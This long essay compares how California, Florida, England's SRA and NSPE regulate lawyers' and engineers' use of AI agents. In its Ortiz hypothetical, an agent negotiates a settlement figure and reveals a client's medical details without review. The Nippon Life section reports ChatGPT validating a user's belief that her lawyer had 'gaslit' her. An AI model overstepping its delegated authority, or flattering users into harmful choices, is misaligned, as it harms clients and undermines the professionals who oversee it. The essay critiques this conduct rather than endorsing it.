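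The State Bar attributes the June changes to public comments in general, but gives no reason for the new wording of Rule 1.1. The most likely explanation is that lawyers found the old wording impractical. Stephens (2026) makes that objection at length in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, although he published the column in July and was still criticizing the March text.

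The June draft on client communication is weaker than the March draft, under which a lawyer could tell which uses of AI called for a conversation with the client. The June draft lists factors to consider, such as the novelty of the technology and the client's sophistication, but sets no point at which they create a duty to tell the client. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer writing in his own name, asked COPRAC for a threshold and proposed wording nearly identical to what COPRAC had just removed. He predicted that without a threshold, lawyers would disclose either every trivial use or nothing.

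### The Practical Guidance on agents

California addresses agents in most detail in the Practical Guidance, the weakest of the instruments. COPRAC's position is that a lawyer who gives software more autonomy takes on a heavier duty to oversee it. Before deploying an agent, the lawyer must understand when it can act without prompting, what data it can reach, and what safeguards would stop an error. Because vendors update their systems, the lawyer must repeat this assessment periodically, and also before using the agent for a new kind of task.

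COPRAC says that without "meaningful attorney supervision and review," a lawyer may not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise act as the client's representative. It also requires lawyers to review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and bars them from letting an AI system file documents or communicate with the court autonomously.

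The confidentiality section addresses the risk that an agent could carry a fact from one client's matter into another or expose privileged material. This risk hardly arises with a chatbot, because the lawyer chooses what to paste into it, but an agent connected to a firm's email, calendar and document system may have standing access to everything there. COPRAC therefore tells lawyers to limit the agent's access and to monitor it. They may not let an agent send client information outside the firm without "appropriate safeguards and human review."

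The guidance is stricter on ordinary outputs than the comment COPRAC drafted a month later. It makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings," which resembles the March wording. Read literally, the guidance would require a lawyer whose agent sorts 300 emails overnight to check all 300 results, whereas under the June comment the lawyer could reasonably check a selection. If California adopts the June text, lawyers will probably treat it as the better statement of the rule, since comments have more authority than guidance.

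COPRAC did not define "meaningful" supervision. If a lawyer clicks "approve" on 40 emails in a minute, a tribunal would later have to decide whether so brief a review satisfied the duty, based on its view of what a careful lawyer would have done.

### Whether Rule 5.3 can cover software

COPRAC bases the duty to supervise an AI agent on the duty of competence rather than Rule 5.3, which covers nonlawyer assistants and is where lawyers would naturally look. A footnote to the Practical Guidance explains that "supervise" has its ordinary meaning unless the text refers specifically to the supervision rules, and adds that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents." Consistent with this, the proposed comment on Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to instruct and supervise their human assistants in the use of AI, so it covers a paralegal who runs an agent but not the agent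 itself.

The wording of Rule 5.3 supports COPRAC's choice, because the rule concerns a nonlawyer whom a lawyer employs, retains or associates with, and refers to that person's conduct. In Florida, the bar's ethics committee considered whether lawyers must supervise AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, a news item from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) answered by analogy. It acknowledged that Florida's version of the rule defines an assistant as "a person," but found many of the rule's standards useful for AI anyway. Lawyers must have policies for AI as they do for assistants, and must review the AI's work when they would review a paralegal's.

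One could try to apply Rule 5.3 to software by treating the vendor as the nonlawyer the lawyer has retained. This works well enough for questions about the vendor, such as how it stores client files, but not for an email sent by an AI agent, because no employee of the vendor wrote the email or could have stopped it.

The choice of rule affects when a lawyer can be disciplined for what an AI agent does. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if the lawyer knew of it, and an agent can do the harm before anyone knows. Under the duty of competence, the lawyer commits the breach by switching on a system without adequate controls, even if the lawyer didn't know about the particular email.

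COPRAC's footnote rightly makes the lawyer responsible for software, but it does so through the duty of competence, which in California is harder to breach than the duty to supervise. The state's Rule 1.1 forbids lawyers to fail in competence "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly," so a single act of ordinary carelessness is not enough. Rule 5.3 requires "reasonable efforts," so a supervisor can breach it through one ordinary lapse. If a lawyer forgets to exclude a sensitive folder from an agent's access, and the agent sends a document from it to the wrong person, a prosecutor relying on competence would have to show that the mistake was gross or repeated, or else turn to the confidentiality duty. If the lawyer had instead failed to give a new paralegal proper instructions, Rule 5.3 might apply.

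At larger firms, one department may install an agent that 200 lawyers then use, and Stephens asks who the supervising lawyer is when such a system runs overnight. Morris sensibly proposes that individual lawyers could rely on tools and controls the firm has approved unless they see warning signs, while managing lawyers would answer for choosing the vendor, configuring access, training users and monitoring the system. Rule 5.1 already requires managing lawyers to maintain policies. The draft comment on that rule would add the use of AI to its examples of what those policies cover, but it does not mention agents or approvals.

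### The argument over agent-specific comments

The draft comments never use the word "agentic", although the court had named such tools in its letter. Stephens, who works for Steno, a company that sells services to litigators, thinks the omission was deliberate and a mistake. He imagines a lawyer telling an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a response. A lawyer who has to verify only the final draft may miss errors in the agent's earlier steps, but having to verify every step would mean the agent saves no time. He predicts that some lawyers will give up on agents and others will ignore the rule.

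Mohebbi and Brewer report that COPRAC is not writing new rules because it considers the existing ones sufficient until AI raises problems they do not adequately address. Until then, guidance and comments can remind lawyers of their duties and help them apply those duties to new tools. The committee accepts that it may later have to amend the rules themselves. LawNext also read the March drafts as implicitly covering agents, because a lawyer who lets an agent research and revise a brief would still have to verify the result and supervise the work.

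Stephens's dilemma between checking only the end product and checking every step is less severe than he suggests, because a lawyer can instead require approval at the points where the agent's work leaves the firm or becomes hard to undo. If an agent takes 200 steps a day, 10 of which send something outside the firm, and each check takes two minutes, checking every step would take six hours and 40 minutes, while checking the 10 outgoing items would take 20 minutes. Morris proposed a version of this for the comment on Rule 5.1, with lawyer approval before important communications, filings, advice and other consequential actions. He would also vary the depth of review with the importance of the task, the agent's autonomy and access, and the likely consequences of an error.

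A lawyer who approves each message before it goes out can catch mistakes only in what the agent tries to send. If the agent overlooks an email that moves a deadline, the lawyer has nothing to approve. The lawyer can find such omissions only by testing the agent or sampling the mail it has handled.

The better criticism of COPRAC is that it left its good guidance on agents in a separate document, of the kind the court feared lawyers would not read. The court had asked it to consider putting such guidance in the comments, which appear alongside the rules. Adding Morris's sentence on approval to the comment on Rule 5.1 would need no new rule and no definition of AI that could go out of date. COPRAC may still add it, since the drafts are not final.

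### SB 574 and the ban on delegating the practice of law

California's legislature moved faster than its bar. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* describes Senate Bill 574 as the first legislation of its kind in the nation and reports that both chambers passed it unanimously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like an ordinary California statute. Legislators were mainly concerned with errors in AI output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on such output.

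The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), nevertheless includes a sentence that is very important for agents: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." Lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors. They may enter confidential or personal information into a system only if access to that information is limited to the lawyer and to authorized people obliged to protect it. They must disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit. A separate provision bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

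Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) asked what "delegate" means while the bill was pending. The statute defines neither that term nor "the practice of law". On a broad reading, a lawyer who has an agent draft a contract for later review has delegated legal work. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, which regulates lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law" and so assumes that they may use it. More plausibly, a lawyer delegates when the software makes the decision or takes the action and no lawyer exercises judgment over it. Morris had asked COPRAC to adopt roughly this view in a comment, to protect lawyers who keep control of important legal decisions and approve important work before anyone uses it.

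Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law* concedes that he has a point but argues that he understates what a statute adds in uniformity and enforceability. On agents, Holland & Hart has the stronger argument. Rule 1.1, the competence rule, covers only gross or repeated failures, while the ban on delegation has no such limit. Because the ban is among the statutory duties of attorneys, State Bar prosecutors can presumably charge a single violation directly. A lawyer who lets an agent answer a client's legal question once may therefore violate the statute without violating the competence rule.

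The statute also departs from the bar's guidance on confidentiality. Under the Practical Guidance, a lawyer may put confidential information into a risky system if the client gives informed consent. The statute has no such exception, so a lawyer may not put that information into a public chatbot even if the client agrees.

The disclosure requirement looks less useful. COPRAC observes that research platforms, document review systems and practice management tools already contain unlabeled AI. If most filings involve some generative AI, most will carry the same disclosure, and judges will learn little from it. It would be more useful for judges to know whether a lawyer has checked the document.

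The legislature settled on a general duty for citations, much like Florida's signature rule. A paper filed in court may not contain any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified," whether or not AI supplied it. An earlier draft also required the attorney to have read the authority, but legislators removed that requirement, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The change makes the rule less effective against misdescribed cases, which citation-checking software also misses. The penalty is also mild, since a lawyer who withdraws or corrects the paper within 21 days of a formal challenge generally avoids sanctions under that section.

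### Florida's list of forbidden tasks

Florida's bar reached a similar ban in a different way. In Opinion 24-1, issued in January 2024, its ethics committee relied heavily on earlier opinions about paralegals, outsourcing and cloud storage, which already identified work that a lawyer could not hand to an assistant. The committee applied those opinions to AI and concluded that lawyers may not give it work that amounts to practicing law, "such as the negotiation of claims," or anything else that depends on their own judgment and involvement.

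The committee treated client-intake chatbots the same way. An earlier Florida opinion lets nonlawyers conduct a first interview if they identify themselves as nonlawyers, ask only for facts and give no legal advice. A chatbot must stay within the same limits and identify itself as an AI program. The committee also saw a risk particular to software, that a friendly chatbot might lead a visitor to believe the firm had taken the case. In Florida, a client's reasonable belief can create a lawyer-client relationship without the lawyer's knowledge.

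The proposed opinion of December 2026 extends this approach to agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under the draft, agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's judgment. The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. Lawyers should warn clients that what they type into an outside AI service may not be covered by attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of evidence.

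The Florida Bar's ethics committee was due to vote on the draft in the week of December 7, 2026. If the committee approves it, the bar's board of governors will probably hold the final vote in the spring. The draft would be only advisory even if the board approved it.

California's guidance allows an agent to do almost anything except deal with a court, if a lawyer supervises it meaningfully. Florida's draft lists some tasks that an agent may never do. A list has the advantages Kaplow attributes to rules, since a sole practitioner who reads "never take depositions" needs no further advice about depositions. But the last item, work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, is a broad standard, and most of the difficult cases will fall under it. For example, choosing which of 50 emails deserves an urgent reply takes some judgment, but lawyers have always let secretaries do it.

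Supporters of an outright ban can argue that a client is entitled to a negotiator who owes duties and can lose a license for breaking them. On this argument, the quality of the software does not matter, because even a more capable agent has no license to lose. But a ban would hurt clients with small claims. If a tenant is owed a $600 deposit, no lawyer can afford to spend three hours negotiating over it, while an agent working within limits that the lawyer and client set might recover most of the money. California's approach does not rule out that arrangement, at least until a tribunal decides what the statute means by "delegate," but Florida's draft apparently does.

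### Colorado and New York

Texts on AI from other states vary in legal force. Colorado's Supreme Court took public comments on proposed AI amendments to its conduct rules in late 2025, including Pogoriler's *Comment on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), and the amendments followed in January 2026. The governing body of the New York State Bar Association, the state's largest bar association, approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The 96-page document includes separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, disclosure and consent, and using AI to record, transcribe and summarize conversations. The guidelines are only persuasive because the association is voluntary and cannot discipline anyone.

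A New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework in the ABA's Model Rules. This could spare a firm with offices in Los Angeles and Miami from needing one policy for agents that negotiate under supervision and another for agents that may not negotiate at all. But states could still change the wording, and the Model Rules could not override a statute like California's.

### An agent with access to email and calendar

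The Florida draft warns that an agent with broad access, told only to manage a lawyer's calendar, might direct other agents to read the lawyer's email, record meetings, notify invitees and write agendas. To see where each state's texts apply, suppose it is early 2027, SB 574 is in force and Florida's draft has been approved as written. A lawyer representing Ms. Ortiz, who fell in a supermarket, connects an agent to the office email and calendar and tells it to arrange a mediation and keep the case moving.

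The duties begin when the lawyer connects the agent to the mailbox, which holds messages from every client, along with phone numbers and medical details that SB 574 expressly counts as personal information. In California, the lawyer must use a system that meets the statute's access restrictions, and under the Practical Guidance should limit which folders the agent can read. In Florida, Opinion 24-1 recommends getting a client's informed consent before disclosing confidential information to an outside AI program. It also draws on an earlier opinion under which overseas paralegals should see only what they need for one client's work and nothing about other clients. Applied strictly, that limit would rule out connecting an outside agent to an ordinary mailbox. But a secretary in the lawyer's own office reads the whole mailbox every day, so the result depends on whether the agent more closely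 resembles the secretary or the overseas paralegal.

Next the agent reads the correspondence and summarizes it. Nothing has left the lawyer's systems. A Florida lawyer should review the summary as if a paralegal had written it. California's guidance calls for review of all outputs, while the June comment would let the lawyer judge how much to check.

The agent then drafts an email telling the supermarket's lawyer that Ms. Ortiz cannot attend on the 14th because she is having back surgery. Scheduling is clerical work, and neither state reserves it for lawyers. But the email reveals a client's medical treatment to her opponent, which might help or harm her claim. California's guidance requires appropriate safeguards and human review before the agent sends it. Florida's confidentiality rule also applies. A lawyer who read the draft would probably delete the reason and offer other dates.

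The supermarket's lawyer replies with dates and an offer of $40,000. If the agent answers that Ms. Ortiz would accept $65,000, it has negotiated a claim, which the Florida draft forbids. In California, the agent has acted as her representative without a lawyer's review, contrary to the Practical Guidance, and its owner has very likely delegated the practice of law in violation of SB 574. If the agent only prepares a counteroffer, and Ms. Ortiz's lawyer agrees on the figure with her before sending it, that is allowed in California and probably in Florida too.

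That evening Ms. Ortiz emails to ask whether $40,000 is a fair offer. If the agent replies with an opinion, it is giving legal advice, which neither state permits it to do on its own. It may acknowledge the message and say that the lawyer will call, but in Florida it should also say clearly that it is an AI program. The call takes place by video, and the agent joins and records it. Under the Florida draft, Ms. Ortiz should know that the agent is present and recording. California's guidance does not address recording, but it requires lawyers to obey the law when they use AI, and California generally prohibits recording a confidential call without everyone's consent.

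Finally, the agent detects that the mediation conflicts with a court deadline and prepares a request for more time. In California, a lawyer must approve the request before it reaches the court, personally verify any citations, and disclose that generative AI helped write it. In Florida, a lawyer who signs the request vouches for its citations. If the agent files the request by itself, the court's records will show when it arrived and in whose name.

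The earlier breaches would be harder to discover. The supermarket's lawyer has no reason to complain about learning of the surgery, and Ms. Ortiz may never find out that software made the counteroffer. If the agent used something it had read in another client's email, that client would almost certainly not know. The lawyer using the agent might be the only person who could detect any of this, and only if the agent keeps a log of what it read and sent. A log would help provide the "appropriate monitoring" that California's guidance calls for, but neither SB 574 nor the draft comments require one.

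## Garfield Law, an AI law firm licensed under ordinary rules

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law Ltd as a law firm in spring 2025. The company is built around AI software, whereas in the California and Florida cases a lawyer connects an AI agent to an existing practice. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The SRA described it as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorized to provide regulated legal services. The SRA considered whether an AI service could meet the rules that bind every other firm, and wrote no AI-specific rule for the purpose.

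### What the regulator checked

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Authorization took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, and Young called the process "very exhaustive." The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Garfield must also carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of all firms, which gives clients who lose money through a mistake a source of compensation that professional discipline alone would not provide.

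The software takes each step only with the client's approval, and the firm agreed to closer oversight of claims during the launch. The software also cannot propose case law, because the SRA regards invented cases as a high risk with language models. This limit prevents the kind of error recorded in Charlotin's database. The SRA's announcement presents the limit as a feature of the product, not as a formal condition of the license.

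The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Garfield as an alternative business structure, a type of firm that non-lawyers may help own or run. Most American states do not allow such firms. The register names Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance.

In *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* (2025), Artificial Lawyer doubted that much of this was new. Many firms already drafted documents with AI and had a lawyer sign them off, and some, such as Macfarlanes in London, offered clients AI tools directly. That is a fair description of the work, but the SRA already regulated those firms, which had lawyers, procedures and a track record before they bought any AI. With Garfield, the SRA had to judge the product and the firm together, before either had any clients.

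### From invoice to hearing

Suppose a customer owes a plumber £2,000. The plumber uploads the invoice and any written contract. The software checks whether this is a valid small debt claim, whether the time limit for suing (usually six years) has passed and how much interest is due. It also checks the official company register for signs that the debtor is insolvent. The software doesn't handle other kinds of claims.

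The plumber then chooses between a "polite chaser" for £2 and a formal letter before action for £7.50, checks the facts in the draft, and approves it. The letter identifies Garfield as an AI service. If the debtor writes back, the software reads the reply, prompts the plumber for any missing facts and drafts a response.

If no money arrives, the software prepares the claim form and supporting documents. Once the plumber has approved and paid for them, it sends them to the court electronically, as Young explains on the firm's podcast, *Litigating AI*. If the debtor ignores the claim, the next step is an application for default judgment, which would let the plumber win without a hearing. If the debtor admits the debt but asks for more time to pay, the software helps the plumber respond. If the debtor defends the claim, the software prepares the bundle of documents and a written outline of the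 argument for a hearing that lasts about an hour.

The client's approval is a good check on facts. The plumber knows whether the boiler was installed and what the customer agreed to pay, but probably not whether the interest is correct or the claim is out of time. For those, the firm relies on the design of its system and on its lawyers. A conventional rule-based program, written to follow the court's procedural rules, controls the process and uses a language model for tasks such as drafting. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer also checks every document a language model helped create before it goes out. The American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* describes Young, the named solicitor, as reviewing all of the platform's outputs.

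At the launch, Young was checking every document in the live claims, but he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident of the results. By April 2026 he said that lawyers rarely needed to change anything and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit", but he gave no figures. Reviewers might make few corrections because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading closely, so the firm would need to plant errors in some drafts to find out which explanation was right.

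Document review also misses some mistakes. If the software wrongly tells the plumber that a claim is too old, there may be no draft for a lawyer to read, and the plumber will probably write off the debt.

### Supervising a firm's system

The American rules in the previous two sections mostly concern an individual lawyer and a particular act, such as verifying a citation or approving an email. English solicitors have similar personal duties. Their regulator, the SRA, reminded them in a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (August 2026), that AI has no legal personality and that they remain accountable for work done with it. But the notice also sets out duties for the firm, which must have effective governance, systems and controls, and an effective system for supervising client matters. The firm's managers are jointly and severally responsible for compliance, so the SRA can hold any one of them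 to account for all of it.

When software acts without review at each step, a rule about the act of review can apply only to the lawyer's earlier decision to switch the software on. The firm must still show why it trusted the system, how it tests it and what it does about errors. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, updated in June 2026, a serious failure of supervision can lead to enforcement even if no client has suffered direct harm.

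The same guidance gives Young's sampling plan some support. For work that is "broadly low risk and standardised," a supervisor may need to see only a small sample, provided it includes work that the supervised person did not ask them to check. The equivalent for software would be to review randomly chosen files as well as those the system flags as difficult.

Suppose Garfield sends 1,000 letters in a month, 20 of them contain a legal error, and a lawyer reads 50 at random. The lawyer has about a 64 percent chance of reading at least one faulty letter (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but on average 19 of the 20 go out unread. Sampling is therefore weak protection for any one client but quite a good way to find a recurring fault, because software that miscalculates interest on one invoice will probably do so on every similar invoice. Once a lawyer notices, the firm can correct the program, trace the affected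 clients and compensate them.

A fictional case study in the guidance illustrates the risk of not checking a sample of outgoing work. Six paralegals advise home buyers using a template, which goes out of date when the developer changes its standard lease. The partner in charge never checks the advice they send. The mistake lasts more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. The case doesn't involve AI, but an out-of-date program would fail faster and in much the same way.

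Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), takes the argument for systems further. She expects the SRA to ask why a firm chose a system and what risks it identified beforehand, and she treats checking outputs as a sign of reactive management. The SRA has not gone that far. Its supervision guidance calls for "appropriate human review" of AI-assisted work, and the warning notice tells solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine. It is unclear whether checking a random sample of Garfield's letters would count as appropriate review, because the passage on sampling was written about people.

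In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that unauthorized staff may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of a solicitor, who remains responsible and must exercise proper direction and control. The SRA reads the ruling to mean that some tasks need approval in advance, while routine ones need less control. If courts apply the same reasoning to software, Garfield could send routine documents without a lawyer reading each one, as long as a solicitor actually directs the process.

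Firm-level regulation has its own weakness, because the SRA sees little of a firm's daily work and relies largely on complaints, reports from judges and self-reports by firms. At Garfield, the person who would decide to check less is also the founder, chief executive and head of finance, and checking less would save the firm money. Many small firms have the same conflict of interest, but few could multiply their output so easily.

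### Results since the launch

Clients had started more than 600 claims by mid-2026, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim started, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. The totals are Garfield's own and don't cover complaints or the share of documents that a lawyer had to correct. Young said that 60 percent of the law firms using the service were pursuing their own unpaid bills, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*.

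In 2026, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court, the firm's first reported trial victory. Garfield's system had prepared the claim, the response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, and the firm hired a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue it. Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise." Young also told the press that AI had not replaced the judge or the barrister, the Law Gazette reported.

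The SRA has since authorized LawFairy, which assesses people's options under British immigration law. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, dates the authorization to 2025, while Thomas dates it to February 2026. LawFairy is a weaker test of AI than Garfield because it reaches its conclusions by fixed rules and uses generative AI only in the interface. An assessment costs £149. In its first completed consumer case, a Swiss man used LawFairy after discovering that his adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category. The system identified the right one. A solicitor at another firm then found further problems and handled the application until it was approved.

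An SRA spokesperson said the regulator had authorized LawFairy in the same way as any other firm. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, worries that complaints procedures may not suit disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. This seems untested, since there is no public case of the SRA disciplining either firm. Meanwhile, the regulator has become more concerned about AI in ordinary practice, where reports of misuse and investigations into it are increasing, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*.

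Garfield's record is encouraging, but it comes from work that is unusually well suited to AI. The court prescribes each step, most of the evidence is an invoice, and the sum at stake cannot exceed £10,000. Long describes small debt claims as a series of "relatively closed problem spaces." Even so, a debtor who ignores a mistaken claim may end up with a judgment against them. Young has mentioned small housing disrepair claims as a possible next step. Those would be a harder test because the parties may disagree about the condition of the home and who caused it. The SRA's guidance also rejects small samples for high-risk work, however many files a firm has, so the argument for sampling debt letters does not apply to a deportation or a child custody dispute.

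### DoNotPay and ChatGPT in the United States

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer," with no licensed firm behind it. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceiving customers. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The SRA had asked Garfield about quality checks before letting it open, whereas the FTC acted only after people had been paying for DoNotPay's service for years.

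Under the final order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, DoNotPay must pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC didn't need an AI statute or a definition of legal practice, because general consumer law already prohibits deceptive claims. But the order mainly restricts what DoNotPay may say about its product. The company can keep selling legal documents without a lawyer's duties of competence and confidentiality, and a competitor that advertised more modestly might never have attracted the FTC's attention.

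In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, accusing it of practicing law without a license through ChatGPT, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether she had been "gaslit," and it agreed that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, brought two lawsuits and made more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

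OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement or abet an abuse of the courts. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for it. The insurer relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s that forbids unlicensed people to practice law. Kalish thinks a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services was the more obvious choice, but Nippon Life did not plead it. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

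Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is really a product liability case, about a system that didn't warn a user when it moved from general information to legal advice. That theory fits the facts better in one respect, because licensing laws exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, and here that person's opponent is suing. The article is less convincing in describing ChatGPT as the only legal resource Dela Torre could reach, since by Nippon Life's account she had a lawyer who gave her the correct answer.

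A victory for Nippon Life could make OpenAI pay damages or lead it to restrict what ChatGPT says about legal disputes. It would not create a license for OpenAI to apply for, and the 1917 statute would still be an obstacle to a company that wanted to do what Garfield does. Some states, including Utah and Arizona, have started to admit new kinds of legal provider. A bill in New York's legislature would instead bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

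England has a different gap. Only six kinds of legal work there are reserved for authorized people, and letters sent before a lawsuit begins probably fall outside them. An unlicensed company could therefore sell the same £7.50 letter without insurance, a named solicitor or any contact with the SRA, as long as it stopped before the claim form.

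## The engineer who sealed AI-drafted plans: NSPE Case 24-2

Garfield's lawyers may eventually take responsibility for debt letters after reading only a sample of them. American engineers have less freedom to do this, because an engineer who seals a drawing vouches for having had responsible charge, or direct control, of the work that produced it. That is hard to claim if software produces a finished drawing in minutes, however good the drawing is.

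The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, considered the problem in Case 24-2, a hypothetical that appears in full in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The ruling is advisory because the society cannot suspend anyone's license, but state licensing boards can, and they enforce much the same rule on seals.

### A groundwater report and a set of plans

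Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, is preparing two documents for a client. The first is a report on a chemical that has recently raised concern as a contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A has observed for over a year. The second is a set of plans and specifications for altering the groundwater infrastructure at that site. Engineer A has strong technical skills but is unsure as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has retired. Engineer A uses open-source AI tools to draft both documents, including newly released drafting software that Engineer A has never used.

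Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for phrases that the software might have copied. After minor rewording, Engineer A marks the report as a draft, seals it and sends it to the client. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site, and neither document mentions AI.

The client finds the report satisfactory, although it reads as if two people had written it, with an introduction far more polished than the section on the monitoring data. The plans are much worse. Some dimensions do not line up, and they lack safety features that local regulations require. The client tells Engineer A to revise the plans.

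### The ethics board's three answers

The ethics board first considered whether using AI for the report was ethical, and found that it partly was. Sections I.2 and II.2.a of the society's code confine engineers to work they are competent to do, and Engineer A understood groundwater. Section II.2.b forbids engineers to sign documents "not prepared under their direction and control." Engineer A's thorough check satisfied that section, much as checking an intern's draft would have. But section II.1.c forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, and Engineer A had put the client's data into the AI tool without asking. The ethics board also thought section III.9, on giving credit, required citations to technical sources, which the report lacked.

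On confidentiality, the ethics board called the upload "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain." The board seems to have confused open-source software with a public website. Anyone may inspect and copy open-source code, but an engineer can often run the program on an office computer without sending the data anywhere. A closed commercial chatbot may be riskier. The ABA's committee approached this better in Opinion 512 by telling lawyers to find out what their particular tool does with the information they enter.

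On the second question, about the plans, the ethics board did not object to AI-assisted drafting itself, but found that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans and handing them over. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, so the board apparently assumed the plans were sealed too.) Engineer A had violated section III.8.a, which requires engineers to obey state licensing law, and had risked violating section II.2.b on direction and control. The missing safety features also conflicted with section I.1, which puts public safety first. The client caught the errors before construction, but that did not change the board's finding.

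The third question was whether Engineer A had to tell the client about the AI, and the ethics board contradicted itself in answering it. In its discussion, the board reasoned that disclosure was warranted under section III.9 because AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents. It relied on Case 83-3, an earlier ruling about acknowledging other people's significant contributions. Yet it concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the AI unless the contract required it, as with other design software. It said engineers should only "consider" disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

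The ethics board's conclusion is easier to defend than its discussion. Section III.9 protects people from having others take credit for their work, and software has no interest in credit that needs protecting. Clients may well want to know how an engineer produced their plans, but that is a separate argument for disclosure, which the board offered only as good practice.

The contradiction makes little difference to Engineer A, because an engineer can hardly ask permission to put a client's data into an AI tool without mentioning the tool. It would matter to an engineer who ran the same software on an office computer and so revealed no client data. That engineer could stay silent under the conclusion but would have to tell the client under the discussion.

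### From computer-aided design to the engineering intern

The ethics board treated AI as the latest in a line of design tools. Almost 35 years earlier, in Case 90-6, it had ruled that engineers could seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design software, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed other engineers who did. In that ruling, the board named AI as the next step and warned that engineers might come to use such software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement."

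Case 98-3 was about a CD-ROM marketed as able to specify, design and cost any construction project. In its advertising, the vendor told engineers who had never designed a highway to click on the "Highways" window. One engineer ordered it and began offering to design and build facilities, despite having no experience with that work or the software. The ethics board found this unethical. Engineer A, unlike that engineer, knew the field, but in Case 24-2 the board still applied the earlier case's principle that technology must not replace engineering judgment.

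Neither precedent fits generative AI closely. The drafting software of 1990 mostly drew what an engineer had already decided, such as a pipe of a chosen diameter along a chosen line, whereas an AI design tool may also select the diameter and the line. The CD-ROM also made design choices, but the engineer who bought it was unqualified, so the ethics board did not have to decide how much of the work a qualified engineer must do.

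The comparison with an intern is more useful. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets the constraints, challenges the proposed solution, and accepts it only after understanding it. Before generating any plans, Engineer A could similarly have listed the safety features that local regulations require, and then checked the plans for each one. That would probably have taken an hour or two and caught the most serious error.

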